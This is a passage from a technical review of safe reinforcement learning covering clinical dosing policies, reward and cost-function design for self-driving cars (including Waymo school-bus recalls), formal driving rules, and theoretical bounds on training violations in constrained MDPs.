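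The study included several checks for this problem. One was the E-value, which measures how strong an unmeasured confounder would have to be to explain the whole result. It was 1.46, so a confounder that changed both the chance of following the rule and the risk of death by a factor of about 1.46 would be enough. In intensive care, close attention from an experienced team could plausibly have such an effect. Another check added hospital and unit characteristics to the analysis of one large group of hospitals and gave an odds ratio of 0.87, with an interval of 0.75 to 1.01, which includes no effect.

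The researchers also tested for associations that should not exist. Following the rule should not affect whether a patient dies in an odd-numbered or an even-numbered hour, and they found no significant link (odds ratio 1.17, interval 0.94 to 1.44). They also found no significant link between mortality and a dummy rule that started vasopressin two hours after the onset of shock for everyone (1.10, interval 0.94 to 1.30). These results are reassuring but imprecise, because both intervals include a spurious association as strong as the main result, though in the opposite direction.

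The link with mortality was also no longer statistically significant when the researchers used two-hour steps or gave every part of the reward equal weight. Kalimouttou and colleagues say that randomised trials are needed before the rule is used at the bedside. Their results are a good reason to run one, especially since the rule would nearly triple the use of the drug.

### What has reached the bedside

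Most new policies are still tested only on past patient records. *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a learned policy for steroid doses outperformed doctors in two databases, based on a fitted model of future rewards instead of importance weights. The paper puts the doctors' average reward at 1.84, which is hard to believe. Survival earned +1 and death −1, and 39% of patients in the main database died, so outcomes alone would give the doctors an average of about 0.2. Bonuses for daily improvement could add at most about 1.05 over a week.

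Li, Li and Li (2026), in *Digital Twins and Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mechanical Circulatory Support Decisions*, found that nobody had yet run a learned policy for weaning patients off heart pumps on live cases, even silently, with its advice recorded but hidden from staff. They recommend evaluating such a policy on records first, then running it silently on live data, then studying how staff use its advice, and only then running a randomised trial.

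The AI Clinician has moved slowly through similar stages. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) defined four clinical hazards to check its advice against. In a later study, off-duty doctors reviewed its recommendations on batches of patient data, so the advice could not affect anyone's care. The next step is Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP2*, which would run the system in real time at the bedside in four intensive care units, with senior doctors evaluating it. The study would have 64 participants and test only feasibility, in preparation for a large randomised trial. In February 2026, more than seven years after the original paper, the registry still listed the study as not yet enrolling.

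Other experiments have randomised doctors instead of patients. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) tested a different sepsis model. On the records of 6,928 patients, importance sampling estimated that the model would outperform doctors overall, but its advantage disappeared in patients with abnormal signs in several organ systems. The researchers then gave 228 physicians six difficult written cases, for which a panel of five experts had rated every possible treatment. Physicians without advice chose an optimal treatment 47.1% of the time. Always following the model's single recommendation would have been optimal 31.8% of the time. Physicians who saw that recommendation chose an optimal treatment 56.3% of the time, which was not significantly better than having no advice but far better than always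 following the model. They often turned a poor recommendation into a better treatment by adjusting the dose slightly.

*Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues, 2023) reports similar behaviour among 24 intensive-care clinicians who used the AI Clinician on past cases. Some followed one part of a recommendation and rejected or delayed another. Treatment in a hospital that adopted such a system would therefore depend on both the policy and the doctors' judgement, and an estimate of the policy's value alone does not measure the value of the two combined.

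Insulin dosing has progressed further, partly because the results appear sooner. A nurse can measure blood glucose several times a day, whereas it may take days to find out whether a sepsis patient survives. *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* (2023) describes a policy that learned by trial and error on a model of patients before it was used on real ones. In a trial with 16 patients, average glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L, with no severe episodes of low blood sugar. The trial had no comparison group, so ordinary hospital care could account for some of the improvement.

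A stronger trial, *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (2025), randomly assigned hospital patients to insulin doses set by an automated system or by physicians. Before the randomised phase, endocrinologists decided whether each patient needed to start or switch an insulin regimen, so the system only had to adjust doses. According to *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, a 2026 review, patients' glucose was in the target range 76.4% of the time with the system and 73.6% with senior endocrinologists. This result was enough to show that the system was not meaningfully worse over five days. The review says only that the system was driven by machine learning, so the trial is better evidence for automated dosing in general than for reinforcement learning.

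Learning directly from patients is easier to justify when no available action can do much harm. The REINFORCE trial (Lauffenburger et al., 2024) used reinforcement learning to personalise messages encouraging people to take their medication. A badly chosen message may be ignored or cause annoyance. Designers can make exploration acceptable by approving every message in advance, but they can't do the same for vasopressor doses, because a dose that saves one patient may harm another.

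## Why is it hard to write the safety constraint down?

Before an agent starts learning in a CMDP, the designer has to supply the cost function and the budget. This means listing every harm that matters and deciding how much of each to accept. The agent then has to recognise from its sensors when a rule applies, and the right rule may change with the task or place.

### Harms that nobody listed

Slack and colleagues use a cost function, ω, that marks each action in each state as safe or unsafe. A designer writing ω for a robot that boils water in an iron pot would have to cover dropping the pot, tipping it towards someone, setting it down on plastic, leaving it on the heat, and other hazards. It is much easier to check whether a robot has completed its task, such as cutting an apple in half.

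If the designer leaves a harm out of the reward function, the agent receives no penalty for causing it. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, give the example of a car that is rewarded for progress but not penalized for its passengers' discomfort, so it may learn to accelerate and brake harshly. They list eight things that a full measure of driving might include, including lawfulness, wear on the vehicle and effects on people outside it. Common official statistics, such as miles per collision, cover only two of the eight.

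The penalty for a listed harm can also be too crude. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) notes that the simplest safety terms give the same penalty for a slow bump as for hitting a pedestrian at high speed. Some designers scale the penalty by the damage, but damage is extremely hard to calculate outside a simulator.

Developers with years of road experience still find gaps in their safety rules. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and drove on. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator. On faster roads, the software did not always stop the car when it detected such a hazard.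 As an interim remedy, Waymo kept its cars away from these roads when flooding was likely, which avoided having to specify how a car should judge a flood.

### What a penalty weight accepts

Many researchers handle safety by subtracting a penalty for each crash from the reward. To work out what such penalties imply, Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and examined 10 of them in depth. Their review first appeared in 2021, so it describes older research.

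One of their tests compares an imaginary trip in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one in which it never leaves its parking space. Almost anyone would prefer the second, but seven of the nine reward functions that could score both trips gave the crash the higher score. The test excluded a tenth reward function because a crash appeared to be impossible in its task.

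For example, the reward function in the original CARLA paper gave the agent 1 point per metre of progress and subtracted only 0.00002 points for wrecking the car, which the agent could earn back by moving a fiftieth of a millimetre. Knox and colleagues calculate that on a 1 km trip, staying parked scores 0, crashing halfway scores about 501 and arriving scores about 1,003. An agent that crashes halfway loses the points for the rest of the trip, so training does discourage avoidable crashes, but even an agent certain to crash would score better by setting off than by staying parked.

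The other two reward functions ranked the trips correctly, so Knox and colleagues asked how much risk they would accept. Suppose the car arrives safely with probability p and otherwise crashes halfway. If G is the total reward for a trip, driving and staying parked are equally good when

G(parked) = p G(arrive) + (1 − p) G(crash).

The value of p that solves this equation is the indifference point. One of the two papers trained a car to cross an intersection. Its reward function gave about −10.1 for a crash, −1 for waiting until time ran out and 0.8 for getting across, so

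p = (−1 + 10.1) / (0.8 + 10.1) ≈ 0.835.

That is about five successful crossings for each crash. A crossing is about 20 metres long and the crash happens halfway through one, so the indifference point is about one crash every 110 metres. Under this reward function, a car that crashed slightly less often than this would earn more reward by driving than by waiting.

The other reward function, for driving through crowds, was the most cautious of the nine, with an indifference point of about 1 km per crash. Knox and colleagues estimate that drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 crash about once per 2,000 km, so none of the nine reward functions set a safety standard as high as a drunk teenager's driving. To match that standard, the intersection paper's crash penalty would have had to be about 180,000 instead of 10, because one crash per 2,000 km is one per 100,000 crossings and each crossing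 is worth 1.8 points more than waiting.

The comparison with teenagers is rough. Knox and colleagues had to assume some of the trip lengths, one of the nine tasks was a racing game, and the human figures include only crashes reported to the police. But only very large errors would close a 2,000-fold gap.

A better argument for low penalties is that they help an agent learn. If the penalty for a crash is 180,000, an unskilled driving agent may correctly learn never to move, and then it gets no practice. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a low penalty and raising it to its true value as the policy improves. That would keep the agent moving without leaving the crash penalty too low in the final objective.

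Knox and colleagues learned how eight of the teams in the audit had designed their rewards. All eight had adjusted them by trial and error until the agent drove satisfactorily, generally without deciding how many crashes were acceptable. Reward weights chosen this way may suit only the algorithm and training time that the team happened to use. Thirteen of the 19 papers also rewarded driving habits, not just outcomes. One penalised lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian behaving unpredictably.

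Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every outcome in money instead. The US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $11.6 million in 2020. At the death rate that Kalra and Paddock used, the risk of death would cost about 13 cents per mile. A weight like this at least has a reason behind it. Other outcomes are harder to price, such as breaking the law, whose penalties include fines, time in court and sometimes prison.

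Later work suggests that the problem persists. Abouelazm and colleagues found that hand-set crash penalties are often hard to interpret because their effect depends on the size of every other term. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), a driving benchmark, draws its collision weight at random between 0 and 3 during training, presumably to produce a range of driving styles. The crash penalty is this weight plus a tenth of the car's speed, so at a speed of 10 it is at most 4 points. Reaching the goal earns 1 point. If a crash also forfeits the goal and we ignore the smaller terms, then even with the largest penalty, driving scores higher than staying parked whenever more than four trips in five succeed, which is close to the intersection paper's figure.

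*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a better check, a score for how closely a reward function's ranking of behaviours agrees with people's ranking. Before training anything, a designer could use this score to catch a reward function that ranks a crash above a parked car.

### A school bus with active signals

Even when the rule is clear and no violation is acceptable, a car can misread the scene. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus displaying its stop signals and to remain stopped. This rule can be written as a simple cost function that equals 1 if the car passes such a bus and 0 otherwise, with a budget of zero.

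A preliminary account by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes an incident in Austin on the morning of 12 January 2026. A school bus had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. An unoccupied Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. It sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there were no crashes.

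The car was running released software and was not learning by trial and error. It had stopped and checked for the fact the rule depends on, but it failed to infer that fact correctly from the scene.

A cost function is defined on the true state, in which the signals are either on or off, but a car has only its sensor data and perhaps a worker's reply. Suppose the car is 95% sure that the signals are off. If it drives on, it will pass an active bus in one case out of twenty. If it waits for certainty, it may block the road behind a bus that is merely parked. The statute sets no threshold for how sure the car must be, so the designer has to choose one, which again means deciding how much risk to accept.

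Some of Waymo's earlier violations had a different cause. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a school bus and then drove around it, close to students who were getting off (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Waymo's recall filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), explains a fault of this kind. The cars also have a rule against blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. In September 2025, most of the fleet received software that changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. Some cars waiting for a bus then determined that they were blocking it and drove on.

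Both rules were reasonable, but in these cases the software prioritized the wrong one. The conflict appeared only after Waymo changed a different part of the system. Waymo finished updating the software on 17 November and filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles in December. It knew of 12 citations related to the fault and no collisions.

The update did not end the violations. Austin's school district reported five more in November after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, and the January case followed. In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the remedy was adequate, as Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the remedy was complete. Waymo says it has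 had no school-bus citation since March 2026, according to St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*. If so, its later changes may have worked, although citations count only the violations somebody caught.

### Rules that change with the task

Slack and colleagues' robot can safely drop a sponge but not an iron pot while cooking. A ban on dropping anything would stop the robot from dropping a sponge into the sink, while a ban on dropping heavy objects would still allow it to drop a knife. The cost function therefore has to account for the object, and probably also for its contents and who is nearby. A designer could perhaps write such a function for one task, but the robot is supposed to take on new tasks, which can go wrong in different ways.

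Driving rules also depend on context. Crossing into the opposite lane is dangerous on an open road, but it may be the only way around a broken-down lorry. Some American states require drivers to keep right unless passing, so Knox and colleagues could not tell whether one paper's reward for keeping right reflected a law or only a habit. Abouelazm and colleagues found that reward functions often set a fixed target speed, usually based on the speed limit, regardless of traffic or weather.

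In medicine, whether a dose is safe depends on the patient. A maximum dose is easy to write down, but it has to be high enough for the sickest patients. The AI Clinician recommended 848 ml of fluid for a recovering heart patient. Any limit that let doctors treat septic shock would have allowed this dose, because patients in shock often need more.

### How much formal rules cover

Some constraints are nevertheless easy to write, and a designer can enforce them strictly. *Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (Gu, 2024) describes a tool that uses two short functions, one to detect a collision and one to detect that the car has left the road. Before learning starts, the tool searches every state that the simulated car could reach and keeps only the actions that never lead to either event. The agent then looks for the best policy using only those actions, so it is safe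 both during and after learning.

This guarantee holds only for the model that the tool searched. Computing time grew exponentially with the length of the driving scenarios, and an early version of the tool allowed only two turning speeds. Gu also had to check separately whether the sensor data would be accurate enough, because a collision function gives the right answer only if the position data it uses are accurate.

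Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of driving rules from the company Mobileye. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed it as a mathematical statement of the minimum that any self-driving car should satisfy. Its rule for following another car sets a minimum gap of

d = vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B).

Here v is the speed of the car behind and u the speed of the car in front. The car behind takes ρ seconds to respond, may accelerate at up to a in that time, and then brakes at b or harder. The car in front brakes no harder than B. The first two terms are the distance the car behind covers before it brakes, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the braking distance of the car in front.

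*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used theorem-proving software to show that this model prevents collisions in the longitudinal direction (along the road). This guarantee covers a common kind of crash, but it depends on numbers that somebody has to choose. Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second, ρ is one second, a is 2 metres per second squared and B is 8. If the designer assumes that the car behind can always brake at 6 or more, the minimum gap is 36 metres. Assuming only 4 raises it to 57 metres. A gap that is too short is unsafe, but other drivers may cut in if it is too long.

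RSS also leaves out much of driving. For example, a minimum following distance does not require a car to wait for a school bus. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) points out that RSS's promise of zero accidents assumes that every car follows the rules, and argues that the line RSS draws between assertive and aggressive driving depends on what a particular society accepts.

Rulebooks are designed to cover more of these obligations. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) developed them for nuTonomy's self-driving cars. Each rule measures how badly an outcome violates it, and the designer ranks the rules by priority. An outcome that violates a higher-priority rule less ranks as better, however badly it violates the lower-priority ones, so the designer doesn't have to decide how many minutes of delay equal one collision.

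A ranking like this could address the fault behind Waymo's December recall, since it can put waiting for a school bus above keeping out of other vehicles' way. It would not have helped in January, when the car had the wrong information about the signals. Strict rankings can also be too rigid. If staying out of the opposite lane always ranks above making progress, a car behind a broken-down lorry will wait indefinitely. The designer then has to add an exception and define "broken down" and "clear enough to pass".

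Reinforcement learning researchers were slow to adopt these rules. In their 2024 review, Abouelazm and colleagues knew of no leading method that used RSS, although Yan and colleagues' highway agent has since used a similar safe-distance rule.

### Why a budget is easier to set than a penalty

The effect of a penalty weight depends on the rest of the reward function. In the intersection task, suppose a designer wants the agent to be less hesitant and raises the reward for getting across from 1 to 10. The crash penalty stays at 10, but the agent becomes far more tolerant of crashes, as its indifference point falls from five successful crossings per crash to fewer than one.

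A budget limits the number of unsafe events, so its meaning does not depend on the reward. One crash per 100,000 crossings is the same limit whether getting across earns 1 point or 10. People who know nothing about the algorithm can discuss the budget and compare it with the human crash rate or a legal limit. The learning algorithm then works out the penalty, just as the two-street car's budget of 0.2 implied a penalty of 20.

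Even a well-chosen budget does not help if the cost function leaves out the harm. Suppose ω counts only collisions and the budget is zero, the strictest possible limit. The Waymo car that passed the bus in Austin would have met this constraint, as would the cars in the 12 cases that led to citations, because none of them hit anything.

Slack and colleagues rely on safety labels instead of a written constraint, because judging whether a robot handled a pot safely is easier than defining every unsafe way to handle one. The remote worker in Michigan also had to judge a single case and got it wrong.

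## How many interactions and how many violations does safe learning need?

If an agent takes N interactions while it learns, and step t causes an unsafe event with probability pₜ, the expected number of violations during training is

p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N = N × p̄,

where p̄ is the average of those probabilities. The identity holds even if one accident makes the next more likely, because expected values add up whether or not the events are independent. Learning from fewer interactions therefore reduces harm unless the average violation rate rises by as large a factor as the number of interactions falls.

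Suppose a robot needs 1,000,000 interactions to learn a task, and 1 in 500 of them is unsafe, for a total of 2,000 violations. A faster method needs only 200,000 interactions. It causes 800 violations if 1 in 250 interactions is unsafe, which is double the original rate, but 4,000 if riskier exploration raises the rate to 1 in 50. The two methods cause the same number of violations when 1 in 100 of the faster method's interactions is unsafe.

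Theorists have proved bounds on both the number of interactions and the amount of violation. Most of these bounds apply to problems small enough for a computer to list every state, which excludes driving with camera images, and they do not apply to large neural networks.

### What a budget adds to the number of episodes

Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, studied CMDPs with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps. Each step has a reward and a cost, both between 0 and 1, so neither can total more than H per episode. The agent has to learn how its actions change the state by acting. It must find a policy whose expected reward is within ε of the best that the cost budget b allows.

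The number of episodes depends on whether the finished policy may go slightly over budget. Under relaxed feasibility, its expected cost may be as high as b + ε, and the algorithm needs about

SAH³ / ε²

episodes. That is the same order as the proven minimum for learning with no constraint at all. Under strict feasibility, the expected cost may not exceed b, and the algorithm needs about

SAH⁵ / (ε²ζ²)

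episodes. Here ζ (zeta) is the room between the budget and the expected cost of the safest policy. In the two-street example, the slow street cost 0.1 and the budget was 0.2, so ζ was 0.1.

Both formulas omit constants and logarithms, so they are better for comparing problems than for predicting how many episodes one will need. Strict feasibility requires H²/ζ² times as many episodes as relaxed feasibility. If an episode has 20 steps and ζ is 2, that factor is 400 / 4 = 100. With 100 states, 4 actions and ε = 1, the formulas then give 3.2 million episodes for relaxed feasibility and 320 million for strict. If ζ were 10, strict feasibility would need only 4 times as many episodes as relaxed.

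The extra factor comes from the safety margin. An agent's cost estimates always contain some error, so to be sure of staying within b, the algorithm aims for a lower budget, b − Δ. This sacrifices some reward. One way to lower the expected cost by Δ is to follow the safest policy in a fraction Δ/ζ of episodes. Each of those episodes loses at most H units of reward, so the average loss is at most HΔ/ζ. To keep it below ε/2, the algorithm sets

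Δ = εζ / (2H).

In the example, Δ is 0.05, so the cost estimates must be accurate to about 0.05. Relaxed feasibility allows an error of about 0.5. Errors shrink with the square root of the number of episodes, so estimates that are ten times as accurate need 100 times as many episodes.

No algorithm can avoid this factor on the hardest problems. The strict requirement matches a lower bound for learners that can sample any action in any state, and an agent that has to reach each state by acting cannot do better than those learners. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) derives the same dependence on 1/(ε²ζ²) for tasks that run continuously instead of in episodes.

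Because costs are never negative, ζ cannot exceed b, so strict feasibility requires very many interactions when the budget is tight. If the budget is one crash per 100,000 crossings of an intersection, the standard that Knox and colleagues derived from drunk teenage drivers, then ζ is at most 0.00001, and for crossings of 20 steps the factor H²/ζ² is at least 4 trillion. With a budget of zero, as in the school-bus rule, ζ is zero and the formula gives no finite number.

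Relaxed feasibility helps little here, because ε must be well below the budget for an excess of ε to be small, and 1/ε² would then be larger than 10 billion. These are worst-case figures, and rare costs can take much less data to estimate. By the 3 / F rule, 300,000 crossings without a crash would be enough to show that a single, unchanging policy meets the budget. But a learning agent has to choose among many policies, and each one it tries may crash.

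### What "zero violation" leaves out

The strict guarantee applies to the policy that the algorithm returns at the end. During training, the agent may exceed the budget in many episodes. Liu, Li and Yang bound the violation during training, but they sum the differences between cost and budget over all episodes before replacing a negative total with zero, so episodes below the budget can offset episodes above it. Suppose the budget is 2, and the agent follows policies with an expected cost of 0 in 500 episodes and 4 in another 500. The total is zero, although the expected cost was double the budget in half the episodes. Counting only the excess over the budget would give 1,000.

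The returned policy also relies on averaging. It is a mixture of the policies from every training episode, with one drawn at random each time. The mixture's expected cost is within the budget, but some of the individual policies may exceed it.

Liu, Li and Yang assume that the agent knows the cost function, and note that their results extend easily to an unknown one. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model* (2025) makes a similar point about rewards, which are easier to learn than how the environment behaves, so learning them does not change the leading terms. However, an agent with an unknown cost function still observes a cost after each action, even though it cannot predict that cost beforehand, so some instrument or person has to supply one. If nobody can say how unsafe it is to tip an iron pot by 30 degrees, the agent has no cost to observe and the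 bounds do not apply. The strict version of the algorithm also takes ζ as an input, so somebody must already know how safe the safest policy is.

### Starting from a safe baseline policy

Guaranteeing safety during training requires some knowledge from outside the agent's exploration. This knowledge often comes from a safe baseline policy, such as a cautious controller that engineers already trust.

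Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, gave their agent a baseline policy and its expected cost, which was below the budget. The agent follows the baseline until it has enough data that even a pessimistic estimate of the baseline's cost is comfortably within the budget. It then chooses, from all policies whose pessimistic cost estimate is within the budget, the one with the highest optimistic estimate of reward. With high probability, the expected cost stays within the budget in every training episode. The guarantee is weaker if the agent knows only that a safe policy exists and what its expected cost is. The running total of violation stays below a fixed limit however long training lasts, but cautious episodes can again offset those that exceed the budget.

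An agent can also try a policy that it does not yet know to be safe, provided that it does so rarely enough. Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, analyse agents that choose at random, before each episode, between the baseline and a new policy. If the baseline's expected cost is at most β and the new policy's could be as high as w, the agent can try the new policy with probability

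(b − β) / (w − β).

Suppose the budget is 2 and episodes last 20 steps, so an untested policy might have a cost as high as 20. The agent can try the new policy in 1 episode out of 37 if the baseline's cost is 1.5, or 1 out of 13 if it is 0.5. As evidence accumulates, the worst plausible cost falls and the agent can try the new policy more often. Once it falls to 4, the agent can do so in 1 episode out of 5, even with the 1.5 baseline.

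A baseline that is only just within the budget therefore makes learning slow, since the agent spends most of its interactions repeating what it already knows how to do. Zuo and Stradi measure the loss as regret, the total reward the agent gives up compared with following the best safe policy from the start. Let d be the baseline's margin, b − β, and T the number of episodes. Their algorithm begins by using the baseline to search for a policy with a larger margin, which then becomes the new baseline. Its regret grows as

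√T / ζ + 1 / (dζ),

and they proved that no algorithm that satisfies the constraint in every episode can improve on this dependence by more than logarithmic factors. Keeping the original baseline throughout gives a regret of about √T / d. With a million episodes, d = 0.01 and ζ = 0.1, and with all other factors ignored, the figures are 11,000 for the search and 100,000 without it.

Theorists call these constraints "hard", but they limit only the average cost. In the 1 episode out of 37 that uses the untested policy, the cost could be ten times the budget. That may be acceptable when the cost measures wear on a motor, but it is much harder to defend when it measures injuries.

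### Expanding a safe set

Prior knowledge can also take the form of smoothness, meaning that a small change in behaviour can make only a small difference to safety. An agent can then start from a few settings known to be safe and work outwards. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) applies this idea to tuning robots. Safety is a number that must not fall below zero, and L is the most it can change per unit of change in the setting. If the measurements show that safety at setting z is at least l(z), then another setting a is also safe whenever

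l(z) − L × |z − a| ≥ 0.

For example, suppose a warehouse robot has to stop before it reaches a wall. Safety is measured as the distance left after an emergency stop, and each extra metre per second of speed reduces it by at most 2 metres, so L is 2. At 1 metre per second, the robot stops with at least 0.6 metres to spare, so any speed up to 1.3 must be safe. If a test at 1.3 leaves at least 0.3 metres, speeds up to 1.45 are safe too. The steps become smaller as the robot approaches its highest safe speed.

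The agent does not have to test every safe setting. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026) describes the usual procedure, which considers only the settings that might expand the safe set or turn out to be the best, and tests the most uncertain of them. The 2016 paper proves that if the safe set can still grow, it will do so after a finite number of tests.

In tasks with many steps, the agent must also be able to leave the states it visits. A robot at the bottom of a ramp it cannot climb may be safe, but it will learn nothing more there. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) therefore lets the agent visit a state only if it can get there and back safely.

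This kind of expansion can get stuck. In a demonstration in *BOATS* (2024), settings were safe between 0.5 and 9 and between 12.5 and 15, and the best setting was 14. An agent that started in the lower region found the best setting in that region but could never cross the unsafe gap. Starting with a few safe points near 14 would have solved the problem, but the designer would have needed to know roughly where the answer was. In *GoSafe* (2021), once expansion stops, the robot tries settings from elsewhere and switches to a backup policy if an experiment becomes dangerous. This works only if the backup can still prevent harm at that point.

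The designer also has to choose L. If the warehouse robot's designer had set it to 6, the first step would have reached only 1.1 metres per second. With a value of 0.5, the rule would have allowed 2.2 metres per second, a speed at which the robot might hit the wall. A cost that is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise is not smooth, so the designer has to find a graded measure. For collisions this could be the distance to the nearest obstacle, but no such measure is obvious for a pot of boiling water.

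### Finding unsafe actions by trying them

Without a baseline or smoothness, an agent can discover which actions are unsafe only by trying them, but it can limit how often it tries them. *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) considers a setting where each use of an action either causes damage or does not. In the strictest version, an action is unsafe if it has any chance of causing damage, and the agent permanently abandons an action the first time it causes damage. Safe actions never cause damage, so the agent never abandons one by mistake.

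If the agent drops an action the first time it causes damage, it uses an action with damage probability μ at most 1/μ times on average. Its expected exposure, meaning the expected number of times it uses unsafe actions whether or not damage follows, is therefore at most the sum of 1/μ over those actions. Suppose three actions are unsafe, with damage probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.001. The agent suffers damage at most three times, but the bound on its expected exposure is 2 + 10 + 1,000 = 1,012 uses, and the action least likely to cause damage accounts for 1,000 of them.

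Finding the best action is harder than ruling out unsafe ones. A single instance of damage is enough to rule out an action that was supposed to be perfectly safe. But Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada point out in *Learning to be safe, in finite time* (2020) that an agent searching for the best action has to keep trying inferior ones, and the number of these trials grows without limit. Two actions may be almost equally good, so more evidence can always help the agent tell them apart.

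The 2021 paper extends the result to tasks with many steps, where damage may occur well after the action that made it possible. The expected number of samples needed to find every unsafe combination of state and action is at most

(L + 1) × (SA / ρ) × ln(SA + 1),

where L is now the longest delay before damage can appear and ρ is the smallest non-zero probability of moving from one state to another. With 100 states, 4 actions, a delay of 5 steps and ρ = 0.01, the bound is about 1.4 million samples. The proof assumes that the agent can sample any state and action at will, which is possible in a simulator but not on a road.

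If the designer tolerates some damage, a single instance no longer shows that an action is unsafe. Suppose the designer allows each action to cause damage on up to 10% of its uses. The agent compares how well an action's record fits a damage rate of 10% with how well it fits a lower rate that the designer has chosen, and abandons the action once the evidence favours the higher rate strongly enough. The designer also sets the largest acceptable chance of abandoning an action whose true rate is at or below the lower one. The table gives upper limits, calculated from the paper's formula, on the average number of times the agent uses each unsafe action before abandoning it.

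| Lower damage rate | 5% chance of abandoning a safe action | 1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 146 uses | about 224 uses |
| 8% | about 1,180 uses | about 1,820 uses |

At a damage rate of 10%, 146 uses cause about 15 instances of damage and 1,820 cause about 182. The designer can reduce that harm by accepting a greater chance of abandoning safe actions, one of which may be the best, or by reducing the lower of the test's two damage rates. The second option widens the range between the two rates, and the test guarantees nothing about actions in that range. Castellano, Min and colleagues found the same trade-off when they simulated 1,000 actions with damage rates between 0 and 20%.

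They also tested whether knowing the unsafe actions speeds up later learning. A simulated robot first learned which movements would lead to a collision in a room with an obstacle, then learned to reach a goal using only the remaining movements. It reached the goal in all 100 test runs. A robot without this knowledge succeeded in only 49 out of 100, both after 20,000 episodes of training and after 50,000. But the first robot had needed two million episodes to learn what to avoid, each of which ended in a collision or after 100 steps. The knowledge would have to be useful for many later tasks to justify that much training.

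### When the limit applies at every step

A limit on every step is harder to satisfy during learning, because an action that is harmless now can leave the agent with no safe option later. For example, a car may enter a bend without hitting anything but be going too fast to stay on the road. *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints* (Shi, Liang and Shroff, 2023) deals with this by working backwards from the end of the episode. An action counts as safe only if it meets the limit and every state it might lead to still has a safe action.

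To stay safe throughout training, their agent needs to know at least one safe way through the task and which states each action could lead to, though not how likely those states are. If the agent overlooks a possible state, it may end up there with no safe way out. If it allows for a state that cannot occur, it may permanently rule out the best action. Their method also assumes smoothness, so that an action close to the best one earns nearly as much reward.

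Even with all this knowledge, safety has a minimum price. Shi and colleagues proved that over K episodes, provided K is large enough, the regret of any algorithm that is safe at every step can be as high as

max{ fH√K / (16√2), H / (24g²) }

or higher. Here f is the number of features that describe each transition. The gap g is the difference between the limit and the highest cost on the known safe path, minus an allowance for how much the results of one action can vary. For episodes of 24 steps, the second term is simply 1/g². It is 100 when the gap is 0.1 and 10,000 when the gap is 0.01. An episode can earn at most 24 units of reward, so 10,000 units is everything the agent could earn in more than 400 episodes.

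Zuo, Stradi and colleagues (2026), in *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints*, drop the requirement that the agent know a safe path. Their agent violates the limit while it learns, and they add up the excess at every step, so steps under the limit cannot offset steps over it. The part of this total that grows with training is at most about H√(SAK). If training lasts four times as long, this bound doubles, while the average per episode halves. An agent can therefore become safer while the total harm from its training continues to rise. If every action that breaks the limit does so by at least some fixed amount, the total grows far more slowly, roughly as a power of the logarithm of K.

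Zuo and colleagues also show that safety constraints can make learning easier. If the constraints rule out the actions with the least predictable results, the rewards of the remaining policies vary less, and the agent needs less data to compare them. But the agent first has to learn which actions the constraints rule out. Identifying an action whose average cost exceeds the limit by 0.1 takes on the order of 1/0.1² = 100 tries. An earlier action may be harmless in itself but lead, once in 1,000 tries, to a state where that unsafe action is the only one available. Identifying the earlier action as unsafe then takes on the order of 100 × 1,000 = 100,000 tries.

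## Can the constraint be inferred from demonstrations of safe behaviour?

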